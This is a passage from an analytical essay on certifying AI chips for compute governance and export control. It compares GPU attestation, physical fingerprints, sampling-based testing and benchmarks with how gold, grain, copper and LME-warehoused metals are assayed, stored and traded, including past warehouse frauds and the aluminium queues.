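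The certificate covers the processor but not necessarily the card around it. In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, the owner of two second-hand H100 PCIe cards found that they reported the device number of the SXM version and had warranty stickers the owner did not recognise. A reply explained that attestation could show, with some confidence, that the processors were real H100s. But the check would still succeed if someone had moved an SXM processor to a PCIe card and got it working. That gap would matter more to a trader than to an export official.

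Nvidia's list has no field for location or owner. The challenge and the reply are data, so a computer in one country can forward them to a chip in another, though timing the reply limits how far away the chip can be. In late November, the server builder Gigabyte said that it had shipped a server with banned Nvidia chips to Malaysia and that the server later turned up in Shanghai, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Investigators can use sales records to find out where a server first went, but its chips would give an equally valid reply in Malaysia or China.

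The list also has no field for hours of use or past repairs, so a chip repaired in a Shenzhen workshop could return the same reply as a new one.

Valid replies from chips can establish the minimum number an owner has access to, but not the maximum, because the owner can leave other chips off the network. Suppose a site returns 1,000 valid replies with 1,000 different identifiers. If no keys have leaked, its owner has access to at least 1,000 chips, though some may be elsewhere. If inspectors see the same identifiers at a second site next month, they know that the owner has shown them the same chips twice. A government that wants to enforce a compute threshold needs a maximum, and would have to get it from sales records, power use or a search of the building.

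### Trusting the maker

The verifier also has to trust Nvidia to certify only real chips and to record their models correctly. If Nvidia issued a certificate for a key in an ordinary computer, the computer could pass as a GPU.

Anyone who uses another company's verifier still depends on Nvidia. Intel's Trust Authority service checks Intel processors directly, but it forwards evidence from Nvidia GPUs to Nvidia and repackages the response. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel's returns an error. A government could check the signatures with its own verifier, but it would still need Nvidia's root key and reference values.

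London's gold market deals with this kind of dependence by sending an applicant's bars to independent referees. But nobody outside Nvidia can confirm which keys it put into which chips unless an auditor watches the production line or Nvidia publishes a permanent log of every device certificate. With a log, an outsider could compare the number of certificates with the number of chips TSMC made. Such evidence might matter most to governments that distrust Washington. Gamers Nexus notes that China's internet regulator has asked whether Nvidia's chips contain American backdoors.

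### When the owner is the opponent

Confidential computing protects a customer's data from the other software on a rented machine, including the cloud provider's. A chip certifier, by contrast, has to guard against someone who owns the machine and can take it apart in private over several months.

In 2025 researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation secrets from some Intel and AMD systems. Intel and AMD replied that their protections are not designed to stop this kind of physical attack. Nvidia, whose GPU attestation works with those processors, said that physical security at the site reduces the risk.

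These replies are reasonable for a cloud customer, who can choose a provider with good physical security, but they are a serious limitation for a certifier, because the guards may work for the company being checked. Someone who extracted a GPU's device key could load it into an ordinary computer, which could then answer challenges in the GPU's place even if the GPU was elsewhere or had been scrapped. The same computer could hold a thousand stolen keys and pose as a thousand GPUs.

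The researchers' success does not show that a smuggler could do this cheaply for every GPU. Each chip has a different key, so a thief who has to extract keys one at a time needs a thousand successful attacks to fake a thousand chips. If the chips were identified by stickers, the thief could fake that many in an afternoon with a hair dryer. Attestation makes fraud much harder, and a certifier could make it harder still by sealing the servers or revoking a key that appears in two places at once.

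### Fingerprints in the silicon

A thief could find a key that a chip stores permanently. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids permanent storage by deriving the key from small, uncontrolled differences between chips. The most common type uses SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, and most cells favour one value because of tiny, random variations in manufacturing. The resulting pattern differs from chip to chip but stays roughly the same each time a given chip starts.

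Guajardo and colleagues measured such patterns in 2007 on FPGAs, chips that users can rewire with software. When they read the same memory twice at a steady temperature, about 4% of the bits differed, and large changes in temperature raised this to about 12%. About half the bits differed between separate memories, as they would between two random strings.

The gap is wide enough to identify a chip reliably. Take a pattern of 256 bits and accept a match if fewer than 64 differ. The average number of differences is:

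- same chip, worst case: 0.12 × 256 ≈ 31
- different chip: 0.50 × 256 = 128

If the bits are independent, the limit of 64 is more than six standard deviations from either average, so false matches and false rejections would be extremely rare. A real system uses error correction to turn the noisy pattern into the same key every time.

The name "unclonable" is too strong. In 2013 Helfmeier and colleagues made a physical copy of an SRAM PUF by editing a second chip so that it started up with the same pattern. A PUF also still requires trust in the maker, because somebody has to record or certify each chip's response at the factory.

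Other researchers have looked for patterns that identify a manufacturer, so that nobody has to register each chip in advance. The 2021 work on SRAM chips tested this on 345 chips. On a scale where 100% means no missed or false matches, the method scored 93% for naming the manufacturer but only 71% for the exact part number. That might help a buyer decide which parts to send to a laboratory, but it would be far too inaccurate for accusing an owner of swapping chips.

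A performance fingerprint identifies a chip by how fast it does certain tasks. *DrawnApart* (Laor et al., 2022) showed that websites could tell apart graphics chips of the same model by timing small drawing jobs. Adding this fingerprint to existing tracking methods let websites follow a typical device for up to 67% longer. That improvement would be useful to advertisers, but it falls far short of identifying every device every time.

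Data-centre GPUs of the same model also differ measurably. Sinha and colleagues (2022) compared them in several large clusters and found that performance varied by 8% on average and by up to 22%. Some of this variation comes from cooling and power supply, so a chip's fingerprint might change when its owner moves it to another rack. An owner can also slow a chip down on purpose. Performance is better evidence of a chip's model than of which individual chip it is, because no adjustment will make an old processor keep up with a much faster one. A performance test can therefore support a signed reply by showing that the hardware behind the key can do the expected work. A much slower computer with a stolen key could not do that work by itself.

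### A chip and a gold bar

A chip with a device key is much easier to identify than a bar of metal. Forgers copied the stamps of Swiss gold refiners, but nobody can copy a device key by looking at the chip. A verifier can also check the chip's identity remotely and as often as they like, whereas testing a gold bar properly means drilling into it.

But a boxed server has to be unpacked, connected and started, with its owner's cooperation, before its chips can sign anything, whereas an inspector can weigh a gold bar on the shelf. The servers in the Super Micro case were in storage, so attestation would have exposed the dummies only if the inspectors had insisted on starting some of the servers. They would also have had to connect their own equipment directly, so that nobody could forward the challenge to the real servers in China.

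A refiner's stamp applies to a whole metal bar, but a device key belongs to only one processor, and the owner can change the board, memory and network around it. To certify a whole server, an inspector would have to record which keys belong together and check the set again after each repair.

Loss of identity also has different consequences for gold bars and chips. A London vault will refuse a bar without an acceptable stamp, and the owner has to pay a refiner to melt it down and recast it. A chip that never answers a challenge still computes at full speed, and a black-market buyer has no reason to request a signature from it. Governments would have to penalize failures to respond, for example by making the first buyer account for every registered chip that stops responding.

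## Testing quality: from assay to benchmark

A reply signed with a device key identifies the chip but doesn't show how well it works. Certifying quality requires performance tests, and a large shipment has too many chips to test each one thoroughly. Commodity markets handle the same problem by testing samples.

### Samples, sealed packets and umpires

Official grain inspectors in the United States push a long hollow probe into a truckload at several set points, or use a mechanical sampler that cuts across a stream of grain. They then pour the sample over a divider, a slotted cone that splits it in half, and repeat this until the portion is small enough to examine. To check wheat for damaged kernels, they examine about 15 grams, or roughly 500 kernels. They also keep part of the original sample on file.

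An owner or buyer who disputes the result can request a reinspection, then appeal to federal inspectors and finally to a central board, which works from the file sample. Some disputes arise by chance. Suppose that 4% of the kernels in a load are damaged, which is the limit for No. 2 wheat. The standard error in a sample of 500 kernels is √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 500), or about 0.9 percentage points. One inspector could easily find 3% and another 5% without either making a mistake.

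Traders in copper concentrate, the ground ore that smelters buy, usually write the procedure for disputes into the contract. A sampling firm takes small amounts at regular intervals during unloading, mixes and divides them, and seals packets for the seller, the buyer and an umpire in case one is needed. The two sides analyse their own packets and exchange results simultaneously. If the figures differ by less than an agreed "splitting limit", they settle on the average. Otherwise an independent laboratory analyses the umpire's packet, and the side whose figure was further from the umpire's typically pays the fee. This discourages both sides from adjusting their results in their own favour.

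A small sample works because these tests measure the average of a mixture. The error depends on the number of kernels in the sample and hardly on the size of the load, so if the grain is well mixed, 500 kernels are as informative about a barge as about a truck. Small samples also work for molten metal, which is even more uniform than grain.

Chips cannot be blended, so a fast chip does not make up for a dead one in the same crate. A certifier also learns little about one chip by testing another, unless their faults have a common cause, such as a design flaw. The certifier therefore has to look for bad chips as well as measure average quality.

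### How many chips to test

Suppose a share f of a large stock is bad and an inspector draws n items at random. Each draw produces a good item with probability 1 − f, so all n are good with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one bad item is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, (1 − f)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, which means:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f)

| Share of the stock that is bad | Items to test for a 95% chance of finding one |
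| --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If a fraction f of a large stock is bad, an inspector needs to test about 3 ÷ f randomly chosen units to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. The size of the stock does not appear in the formula, so 299 chips are as good a sample of a million as of 100,000. A small stock needs somewhat fewer tests. If 5 servers out of 100 are bad, 45 tests are enough, compared with 59 for a large stock with the same share of bad servers, because each good server removed makes the next one drawn more likely to be bad.

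The formula also assumes that the test never misses a bad item. If the test catches only half of them, f is effectively halved, and finding a problem that affects 1% of items takes 598 tests.

Sampling works better for checking quality than for checking custody, because a buyer can tolerate a few weak chips in 10,000, while an official may want to know whether a single chip is missing. To have a 95% chance of detecting one missing chip, the official would have to check 9,500 of the 10,000, so sampling would save little work.

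### When the owner picks the sample

The draws must also be random, and an owner who controls access to the stock can prevent that. In a warehouse with 100 real servers and 900 dummies, inspectors who pick ten at random are almost certain to find a dummy. But if the owner's staff choose which servers to unpack and switch on, the inspectors can ask for as many as 100 and see only working ones.

The owner can also keep dummy servers from being tested by saying they are under repair, if inspectors accept other servers in their place. Inspectors would have to count a chosen server as a failure until they had tested it. They would also need to draw their sample from the maker's sales records, because an owner could leave servers off its own list.

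An accurate test can mislead if someone has tampered with the sample. In the 1990s the Canadian company Bre-X reported an enormous gold deposit at Busang in Indonesia. Somebody had added gold to the crushed rock before it reached an outside laboratory, which correctly measured the gold in the bags it received. The fraud came to light in 1997, after another firm drilled its own holes and found almost no gold.

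### How much identical chips differ

Inspectors need to know how much good chips vary before they can call a chip bad. *ClusterBench* (2026), which proposes a system for testing whole clusters continuously, explains that small manufacturing differences affect how fast each chip can run and how much current it leaks. Power management then turns this variation into differences in speed.

*Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha et al., 2022) covered more than 90% of the GPUs in five large US computing centres and found that performance varied by 8% on average. The slowest outliers took up to 1.5 times as long as the median GPU. The pattern held for every application, GPU vendor and cooling method in the study.

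Slow GPUs also tend to stay slow. *PAL* (2024), a study of how to assign jobs in such clusters, notes that the variation persists across days of the week and times of day, and that temperature explains only part of it. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) says that programs which do more arithmetic show more variation, and suggests that operators benchmark their GPUs periodically to find the weak ones. Benchmarking a cluster of thousands of GPUs takes a lot of time and labour, but one round may be enough if each chip's relative speed is stable.

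This evidence is a weak basis for a pass mark. The five-centre study used GPUs older than the H100, and *ClusterBench* points out that all these studies ran whole applications instead of comparing separate components such as memory. If a certifier set the limit too close to a chip model's typical score, it would fail sound chips, but a generous limit would pass some that a renter would reject.

### Failures, silent errors and wear

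Speed is only part of quality, because a fast chip may soon break down. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a training job on 16,384 H100 GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the stops and faulty high-bandwidth memory caused 72. If each of those 220 faults hit a different GPU, the yearly failure rate would be about 9%. That may be too high for an older cluster, since electronics often fail early. It probably also includes some GPUs that worked again after a restart.

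A newer chip can be more reliable in some parts and less reliable in others. Cui and colleagues (2025) studied two and a half years of records from Delta, an academic system with 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs. Memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on an H100, the newer chip, as on an A100, perhaps partly because each H100 had more memory. Other critical parts of the H100 were more reliable than the A100's.

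Silent data errors are harder to notice than crashes because the chip returns a wrong answer and keeps running. In 2021, Meta engineers described a server processor that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, although it handled many similar calculations correctly. Silent errors caused six of the 419 stops in the Llama 3 training run. In its 2023 report on its Gemini models, Google said it expected such errors to affect training every week or two.

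These faults are hard to find by sampling. When Alibaba tested more than a million server processors, it found silent errors in about 3.6 per 10,000. At that rate, an inspector would need to test some 8,300 processors for a 95% chance of finding a faulty one, even with a perfect test. A real test would miss faults that appear only with particular numbers or at particular temperatures. Data-centre GPUs may have a different rate, but the need for such large samples explains why large operators keep testing machines in service.

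Used chips also wear. Repeated heating and cooling strains the solder joints, and memory cells fail. A worn chip may still score like a new one, because its firmware runs it at the same clock speed until something breaks. Error records are a better guide to wear. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have spare rows of memory and count how many they have used to replace faulty ones, so a high count is a warning. But the count is stored on the board, so a workshop could separate a processor from its record by moving it to another board.

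Copper doesn't wear out in a warehouse, so an old assay is still accurate if nobody has swapped the metal. A certificate of a chip's speed might also stay accurate for years, but a certificate of its reliability would need an expiry date because chips wear out with use.

### Why a cluster is not the sum of its chips

A buyer who receives one bad cathode in a lot of copper loses only that cathode, but one slow GPU can delay a whole training job. When many GPUs train one model, they repeatedly stop to exchange results, so the slowest sets the pace for all of them, as *PAL* explains. If one GPU in a thousand takes 1.5 times as long as the others, the whole job can take 1.5 times as long.

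Larger jobs are more likely to include a bad chip, and the same formula gives an inspector's chance of finding one in a sample. If 1% of GPUs are slow, a random set of 64 has a 47% chance of containing at least one, and a set of 1,000 almost certainly does. Failures also interrupt larger jobs more often. At the failure rate of the Llama 3 run, a single server with eight GPUs would stop about once every nine months, so its owner might consider it very reliable.

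The network can also slow a job even when every chip works perfectly. So to certify a cluster, a tester has to run a job across all of it rather than rely on certificates for the individual chips.

US export rules add chips' scores together, which is acceptable for setting an upper limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule of 19 November on data centres that serve companies based in China and other embargoed countries. The rule requires a licence for chips going to a centre that provides such customers with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the official measure of a chip's peak arithmetic. About 760 H100s reach that total. Data centres count together if they are networked to work as one.

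### Today's benchmarks and who pays for them

The industry has several tests, all designed for buyers.

| Test | What it covers | Who does the testing | Where the money comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLPerf | Time to train or run standard AI models | Chip makers, server builders and cloud firms, on their own machines | Members of the consortium MLCommons, including Nvidia, AMD and Google |
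| SF Compute's acceptance test | Each server, then the whole cluster | SF Compute and the supplier | SF Compute's marketplace business |
| SiliconMark | Speed of individual GPUs | Users of Silicon Data's software | Silicon Data's customers |
| ClusterMAX | Cloud providers, in tiers from Platinum down | The research firm SemiAnalysis | SemiAnalysis's research and consulting business |

MLPerf has the most thorough rules. In its training test, companies run a fixed task until the model reaches a set accuracy, and rival companies review one another's results before publication. This review resembles the exchange of assays in the copper trade, since the reviewers have a commercial reason to find mistakes. But companies choose which machines to enter and tune them carefully, so the results show what a type of machine can do, and a customer's own machine of that type may do worse.

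An acceptance test examines the actual cluster that a customer will use. It comes closest to a commodity inspection, although SF Compute has an interest in the outcome because it can't rent out a cluster that fails. But it also has to deal with the complaints if a bad cluster passes.

Silicon Data, which produces SiliconMark scores, has the same chief executive as Compute Exchange, where a trusted score could help a seller find a buyer. The scores may still be accurate, but a government would want a second laboratory to repeat some of the tests.

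ClusterMAX is more like a list of approved brands than an assay. The second edition, published in November 2025, rated 84 providers on criteria such as security, storage, networking and reliability. SemiAnalysis tests a provider's service and talks to its customers, then rates the company as a whole. A Gold rating therefore gives renters no assurance about the servers they receive. SemiAnalysis also sells its research to the industry it rates.

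None of these schemes has an equivalent of the sealed third packet. If a buyer and seller disagree about a cluster's speed a month after delivery, they can test it again, but the cluster may have changed since the first test.

### Settings that change the result

An owner can lower a chip's power limit or clock speed in seconds to make it look weaker, and restore them just as quickly after the inspectors leave. Makers can also limit a chip's performance through software. In 2021 Nvidia released the RTX 3060, a consumer card whose software roughly halved the speed at which its hardware could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that more cards would go to gamers. A few weeks later Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the restriction on some cards.

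Software can also inflate a score. In 2003 Futuremark, which made a popular graphics benchmark, found that Nvidia's drivers recognised the test and skipped some of the work. When Futuremark blocked this, one card's score dropped by 24%. The two companies later agreed to call the drivers' behaviour "application specific optimization" instead of cheating. MLPerf's rules forbid software that detects the benchmark and changes its behaviour in response. Better cooling and a higher clock speed can raise a score honestly, but the chip may not sustain that performance for as long as the customer needs.

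It is easier to detect a chip made to look faster than it is than one made to look slower. A correct answer to a fresh problem, delivered on time, proves that some hardware did the work, and inspectors can rule out outside help by disconnecting the machine. A slow answer proves very little, because any chip can run slowly. A benchmark can therefore establish a chip's minimum performance but not its maximum. To establish the maximum, export officials need the design documents, an examination of the silicon, or evidence that nobody can undo the restriction on the chip's performance. Attestation helps by showing which firmware is running, but the owner may be able to load different firmware later.

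Someone can tamper with a sample, as at Busang, but a gold bar has no settings that could make it 995 fine during the assay and 999 fine the next day. The assay measures a property of the bar itself, so the result is both a lower and an upper limit on its fineness.

### The official test for exports to China

In January 2026, a US rule on sales to China introduced the closest thing to an official assay for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800. The MI325X's is about 20,900 based on AMD's published figures, so raising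 its clock speed by half a percent would put it over the limit.

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm the technical claims in the exporter's licence application. It has to check that four figures are at or below those declared:

- total processing performance
- memory bandwidth
- the speed of the chip's connections to other hardware
- the amount of memory in the package

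The laboratory may choose a representative sample of a batch instead of testing every chip. Letting the laboratory choose is an improvement on the copper trial, where producers normally pick the metal they send. But the rule sets no sample size or test method. Testing one chip might be enough to show that a model exceeds its declared figures by design. To find a few hidden chips that are more powerful than the rest of a shipment of 10,000, the laboratory would need to run hundreds or thousands of tests, or check every chip's identity.

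An "at or below" limit is harder to test, because a low bench measurement cannot rule out a higher theoretical peak. The laboratory would also need the maker's design data.

Under the rule, the exporter chooses the laboratory that does this work and gives its name to the government. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It may not own a stake in any party to the sale or gain from the export except through its fees. These conditions exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a laboratory that wants repeat business still has a reason to please the exporter. The Bureau of Industry and Security can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and promises to check exporters' statements itself. The rule requires neither a reserve sample nor an umpire, both of which the copper trade uses.

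Testing in the United States also lets the government tax chips bound for China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips sent to America for testing can be taxed as imports. Nvidia's first licence, for a small number of H200s, came with both an inspection in the United States and a 25% duty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). The duty may be as important a reason for testing there as the quality of American laboratories.

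The certificate is little help once the chips arrive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that buyers can redirect chips inside China and that shell companies can hide who uses them. Under the rule, exporters describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, but the laboratory doesn't examine either.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress that China had received "very few" H200s and that the list of applications was confidential, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reported in August that the first shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue.

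Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing had been restricting imports, and about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to enter mainland China.

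Those figures are hard to reconcile. At an assumed $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 H200s, so most of the chips in Hong Kong must either have arrived by another route or not yet have been counted as sales. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any H200s that went there under the January rule should already have a laboratory certificate. Neither the laboratories' names nor their results are public, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the chips have one.

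## Approved warehouses and title documents, and how they have failed

A laboratory certificate describes an item on the day of the test. It is of little use later unless somebody has kept the owner from swapping or moving the item. For this, metal exchanges rely on approved warehouses, which lock up the metal and issue the warrant that carries title to it.

### The life of a warrant

Every approved warehouse company signs the LME's *Warehouse Agreement* (2026), which sets out how to handle each lot of copper on arrival. Staff first inspect the metal and its papers for broken straps, visible contamination, unlisted or mixed brands, and documents that don't meet the rules. They don't have to assay the metal, and they need to open a bundle only if something suggests a defect inside. They must weigh all the metal on scales that an independent institution checks at least every three months.

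If the lot passes, the warehouse issues a warrant through LMEsword, the LME's central electronic register. The warrant lists the brand, country of origin, shape, weight and number of bundles, and the rent. A label on the metal carries the lot or warrant number so staff can find that exact lot. Since 1 December, under the LME's *Physical Markets Reform 2026* (2026), warehouses must also file a standard set of data about the metal when they issue the warrant. In some countries the warrant is still on paper, but a depository keeps it and only the electronic record changes hands.

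To sell the copper, the holder transfers the warrant in LMEsword and the metal stays where it is. The buyer takes over the storage contract automatically. The warehouse can withhold the metal for rent and charges that the current holder owes, but not for a previous holder's debts, so a buyer doesn't have to investigate earlier owners.

A holder who wants the metal cancels the warrant, after which nobody can sell it. The holder then pays the rent due and a "free on truck" charge for loading, and sends shipping instructions. The warehouse company Verbrugge International (2025) requires both payments before a customer may request delivery, and keeps charging rent until the day of collection. Warehouses must handle requests in the order they arrive.

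After that, the LME no longer vouches for the metal. Warehouses report each month how much LME-brand metal they hold off warrant, but not who owns it. An owner who wants to put the metal back on warrant has to ask the warehouse, which may refuse.

### Who may run an approved warehouse

The LME (2026) inspects a warehouse company's premises before listing it and asks for evidence of its capital and insurance. Once listed, the company files audited accounts and a cash-flow forecast every year. If the LME is worried about the company's finances, it can demand more capital within seven days, require a bank guarantee or cash, or stop the company from issuing new warrants. Warehouse companies acknowledge in their agreement with the LME that such a demand could hasten their insolvency.

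The company's insurance must cover unexplained losses and losses from mistakes, negligence or fraud by its staff. The warrant holder is responsible for insuring the metal itself.

Under a draft policy that the LME published in 2014, a warehouse company needs staff with experience of storing metal, and each warehouse needs at least two loading doors and must be close to a major highway. Warehouses must be near water unless they are at inland locations, and those in the United States and four European countries must also be near a railhead. A company that controls most of a port's berths or haulage could fail to qualify, because it could use that control against rival warehouses.

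The LME approves locations separately. In 2014 it proposed that a port should have at least three berths with 11 metres of water, and room for more than one warehouse company. Local law also had to let owners remove their metal if a warehouse went bankrupt. The LME amended this condition in July 2024 in connection with listing the Saudi port of Jeddah. It concluded in its *Decision Notice Proposed Amendment to the Policy on the Approval of* (2024) that the benefits of adding Jeddah outweighed the concern, and undertook to monitor the risk of a warehouse insolvency there. The policy still says that a location should be in an area that consumes more of the metal than it produces, so metal that leaves the warehouse is close to somebody who can use it (LME, 2024).

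Warehouse companies may not trade LME contracts, since they know before anyone else when a large amount of metal is about to leave. But trading houses may own warehouses. If a trading company and a warehouse are linked by a stake of 20% or more, the warehouse must keep confidential information from the traders, and an accounting firm checks that it does. From 1 January 2027, all warehouses will need these information barriers. A few respondents to the LME's consultation objected that the barriers do nothing about the financial incentive to share information.

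At least once a year, the warehouse must visually inspect all its metal and pay an independent, LME-approved auditor to count everything on warrant. The LME's own staff can also inspect, without notice if they think it necessary. The LME has been revising these controls since at least 2015, when its *Changes to the Warehouse Agreement* covered stock counts and security, among other subjects.

### What the holder relies on

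A warrant in effect makes three promises, and different controls protect each of them.

| Promise | Main controls |
| --- | --- |
| The metal is real | Approved brands, certificates of analysis, visual checks and weighing on arrival |
| Each lot is counted once | A single register, a ban on duplicate warrants, a yearly independent count |
| The holder can take it out | Minimum daily shipments, limits on charges, checks on the company's finances, local bankruptcy law |

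A warehouse can keep two of these promises perfectly and still break the other.

### Stones in the nickel bags

On 17 March 2023 the LME cancelled nine warrants for 54 tonnes of nickel at a Rotterdam warehouse run by Access World, because the contents of the bags did not meet the contract. Sources told Reuters that the bags held stones, according to Kitco's *Nickel that failed LME standards was found in Access World warehouses* (2023). One source said the warrants belonged to JPMorgan, which had earlier found falsely stamped gold bars in its vaults. Fastmarkets' *Access World and the non-nickel stones* valued the missing nickel at more than $1.2 million.

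No routine inspection caught the problem. Mining.com's *LME rocked by new nickel scandal after finding bags of stones* explains that the LME heard reports of stones in nickel that had already left the warehouse, and Access World then checked what remained. Fastmarkets understood that the bags had gone on warrant at the start of 2022. If so, auditors had probably included them in at least one yearly count, but counting bags doesn't show what is in them.

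Weighing should have exposed the stones, because nickel is more than three times as dense as ordinary rock and a bag of stones that looks the right size is far too light. The LME's *Invalidation of Nine Nickel Warrants and Asian Hours Nickel Trading Postponement* (2023) confirmed that the bags' weight revealed the stones, and added that the compulsory weighing on arrival would identify such bags. Either the warehouse had not weighed them properly or somebody had replaced the contents afterwards. Better weighing on arrival would not prevent a later swap, so the two explanations call for different remedies.

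Opening bags at random would have been a poor substitute for weighing. The nine warrants were 0.14% of the 6,337 nickel warrants then in force. If the bags were all the same size, the same share of bags was bad, and the detection formula for a 95% chance of finding one gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00142) ≈ 2,100 bags

An inspector who opened 100 bags would have had only a 13% chance of finding any stones. Even when opening just one bag per lot, the inspector would still need to sample about 1,800 of the 6,337 lots. Weighing is quick enough to do for every bag, so inspectors don't have to rely on a sample.

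The LME asked all its warehouses to check their nickel again. Six days later, *Completion of Nickel Warrant Checks and Confirmation of Asian Hours Nickel Trading* (2023) reported that the warehouses had inspected every lot of bagged nickel on warrant and found no other problems. The LME's own inspectors had tested samples alongside them. The LME also delayed the return of nickel trading in Asian hours by a week. It did not change its arrival procedures then, because it considered them robust, but said it would ask its committees whether to do more.

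The LME pointed out that its other metals cannot be delivered in bags and are stored in plain view. A boxed server is more like a bag of nickel than a copper cathode, and it is harder to check by weight than the nickel because a forger can easily make a dummy as heavy as the real server. A warehouse for AI chips would have to turn on the servers and check for a cryptographically signed reply from the chips, both on arrival and at later inspections.

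### One cargo, several lenders

In the Qingdao fraud of 2014, much of the metal was real, but more than one party had a claim to it. Qingdao is a port in eastern China that the LME had not approved, and traders there used ordinary warehouse receipts instead of LME warrants. That summer the authorities were investigating Dezheng Resources, a private Chinese metals company, on suspicion of pledging the same copper, aluminium and alumina (the powder smelted into aluminium) to several lenders. Each lender had a receipt that looked valid by itself and could see a pile of metal at the port. The lenders could have discovered the fraud by comparing their receipts, but they had no common register that would let them do this.

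The losses emerged over the following months. Citic Resources, a Hong Kong-listed company, asked a court to secure about 223,000 tonnes of alumina it owned at the port, and learned that about 123,000 tonnes could not be found. South Africa's Standard Bank disclosed an exposure of about $170 million. In December 2018 a court in Qingdao sentenced Dezheng's chairman, Chen Jihong, to 23 years in prison and fined the company about 3 billion yuan, then roughly $435 million.

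In a related London case, the American bank Citi had bought metal from the trading house Mercuria, which had agreed to buy it back later. When the scandal broke, Citi demanded early payment of about $270 million and handed over the warehouse receipts. In May 2015 the High Court decided that handing over the receipts did not count as delivering the metal, so Mercuria did not yet have to pay. Under English law an ordinary warehouse receipt does not usually carry title. A new holder gains possession only when the warehouse acknowledges that it now holds the goods for that person, a step lawyers call attornment.

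LMEsword handles this step by having an agent make the acknowledgement on the warehouse's behalf. To guard against double pledging, the LME's rules also require warehouses to take all reasonable steps to prevent duplicate warrants, and to tell the LME the same day if they suspect that another receipt is in circulation for metal on warrant. A warehouse that stores copper for the LME may not also store copper for delivery on another exchange, which makes it harder to use the same copper to back contracts on both.

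These rules still depend on the warehouse's honesty. A dishonest operator could issue a private receipt for a lot already on warrant and give it to a lender who did not check LMEsword. The yearly count would not reveal this, because the number of lots would match the number of warrants. The LME tries to protect such lenders by requiring warehouses to warn customers that metal in their sheds may belong to someone listed in the register.

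Lenders also accept AI chips as security for loans, and if each keeps its own records, two of them could lend against the same chip without knowing it. A device key would let them discover this, but only if they compared records.

### Two years in the queue

In the 2010s, owners of aluminium in LME warehouses faced long queues to get it out, even though the metal was genuine and the registers were accurate. After the financial crisis of 2008, factories used less aluminium and much of the surplus went into LME warehouses. The largest stocks built up in Detroit, where Goldman Sachs had bought the warehouse company Metro in 2010, and in the Dutch port of Vlissingen, where the main operator belonged to the trading house Glencore. By 2014 an owner who cancelled a warrant in Detroit had to wait more than 600 days for the metal, and the wait in Vlissingen was about two years.

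The rules allowed this because they set a minimum rate for shipments that hardly grew with the stock. Under the LME's 2014 draft, even a warehouse company with 900,000 tonnes or more in one location had to ship only 3,000 tonnes a day. Suppose that it held 1.5 million tonnes and owners cancelled warrants for 1.2 million:

1,200,000 ÷ 3,000 = 400 working days, or about 560 calendar days

Owners kept paying rent while they waited. At around 50 cents a tonne per day, 600 days of rent came to $300 a tonne. A warehouse that expected this income could afford to pay other owners to bring in more metal, which would later join the queue. In November 2014 a US Senate subcommittee reported that Metro had also paid some owners to cancel their warrants and move metal from one Metro warehouse to another. These deals lengthened the queue for other owners without putting any aluminium on the market. Goldman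 denied wrongdoing.

The queues also distorted the price. A seller of LME aluminium chooses which warrant to deliver, and the cheapest warrants were for metal at the back of a long queue. The LME price therefore reflected aluminium that nobody could use for many months, and factories that needed metal at once had to pay a growing premium on top of that price. Chicago wheat had the opposite problem in the same years because its storage was too cheap.

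The LME first tried to make warehouses ship more. It consulted on queues in July 2013 and adopted twelve measures that November, according to the LME's *Consultation on Proposed Amendments to the Policies and Procedures* (2014). The main one required warehouses with queues of more than 50 days to ship out extra metal, on top of the daily minimum, if they kept taking metal in. A lawsuit by the Russian producer Rusal delayed this rule until February 2015. The LME's *Adjustment to the Decay Factor in the Linked Load In Load Out* (2015) then tightened it so that queues would shrink faster. The 2014 consultation draft also stopped a warehouse company from counting as shipments any transfers to its own sheds in the same location.

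Later reforms reduced the profit from a queue. In 2015 the LME limited the rent that owners pay while they wait, and it amended the limit in 2019. Rent now falls to zero after 80 days, as Mining.com explains in *LME to consider replacing warehouse rent caps with fixed daily load-out*. The LME (2016) also capped the rent and loading charges that warehouses may publish and froze the caps for five years. It has since extended the freeze until March 2032.

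The long queues in Detroit and Vlissingen eventually cleared. The reforms probably helped, but the LME's aluminium stocks were also falling, which shortens queues under any rule.

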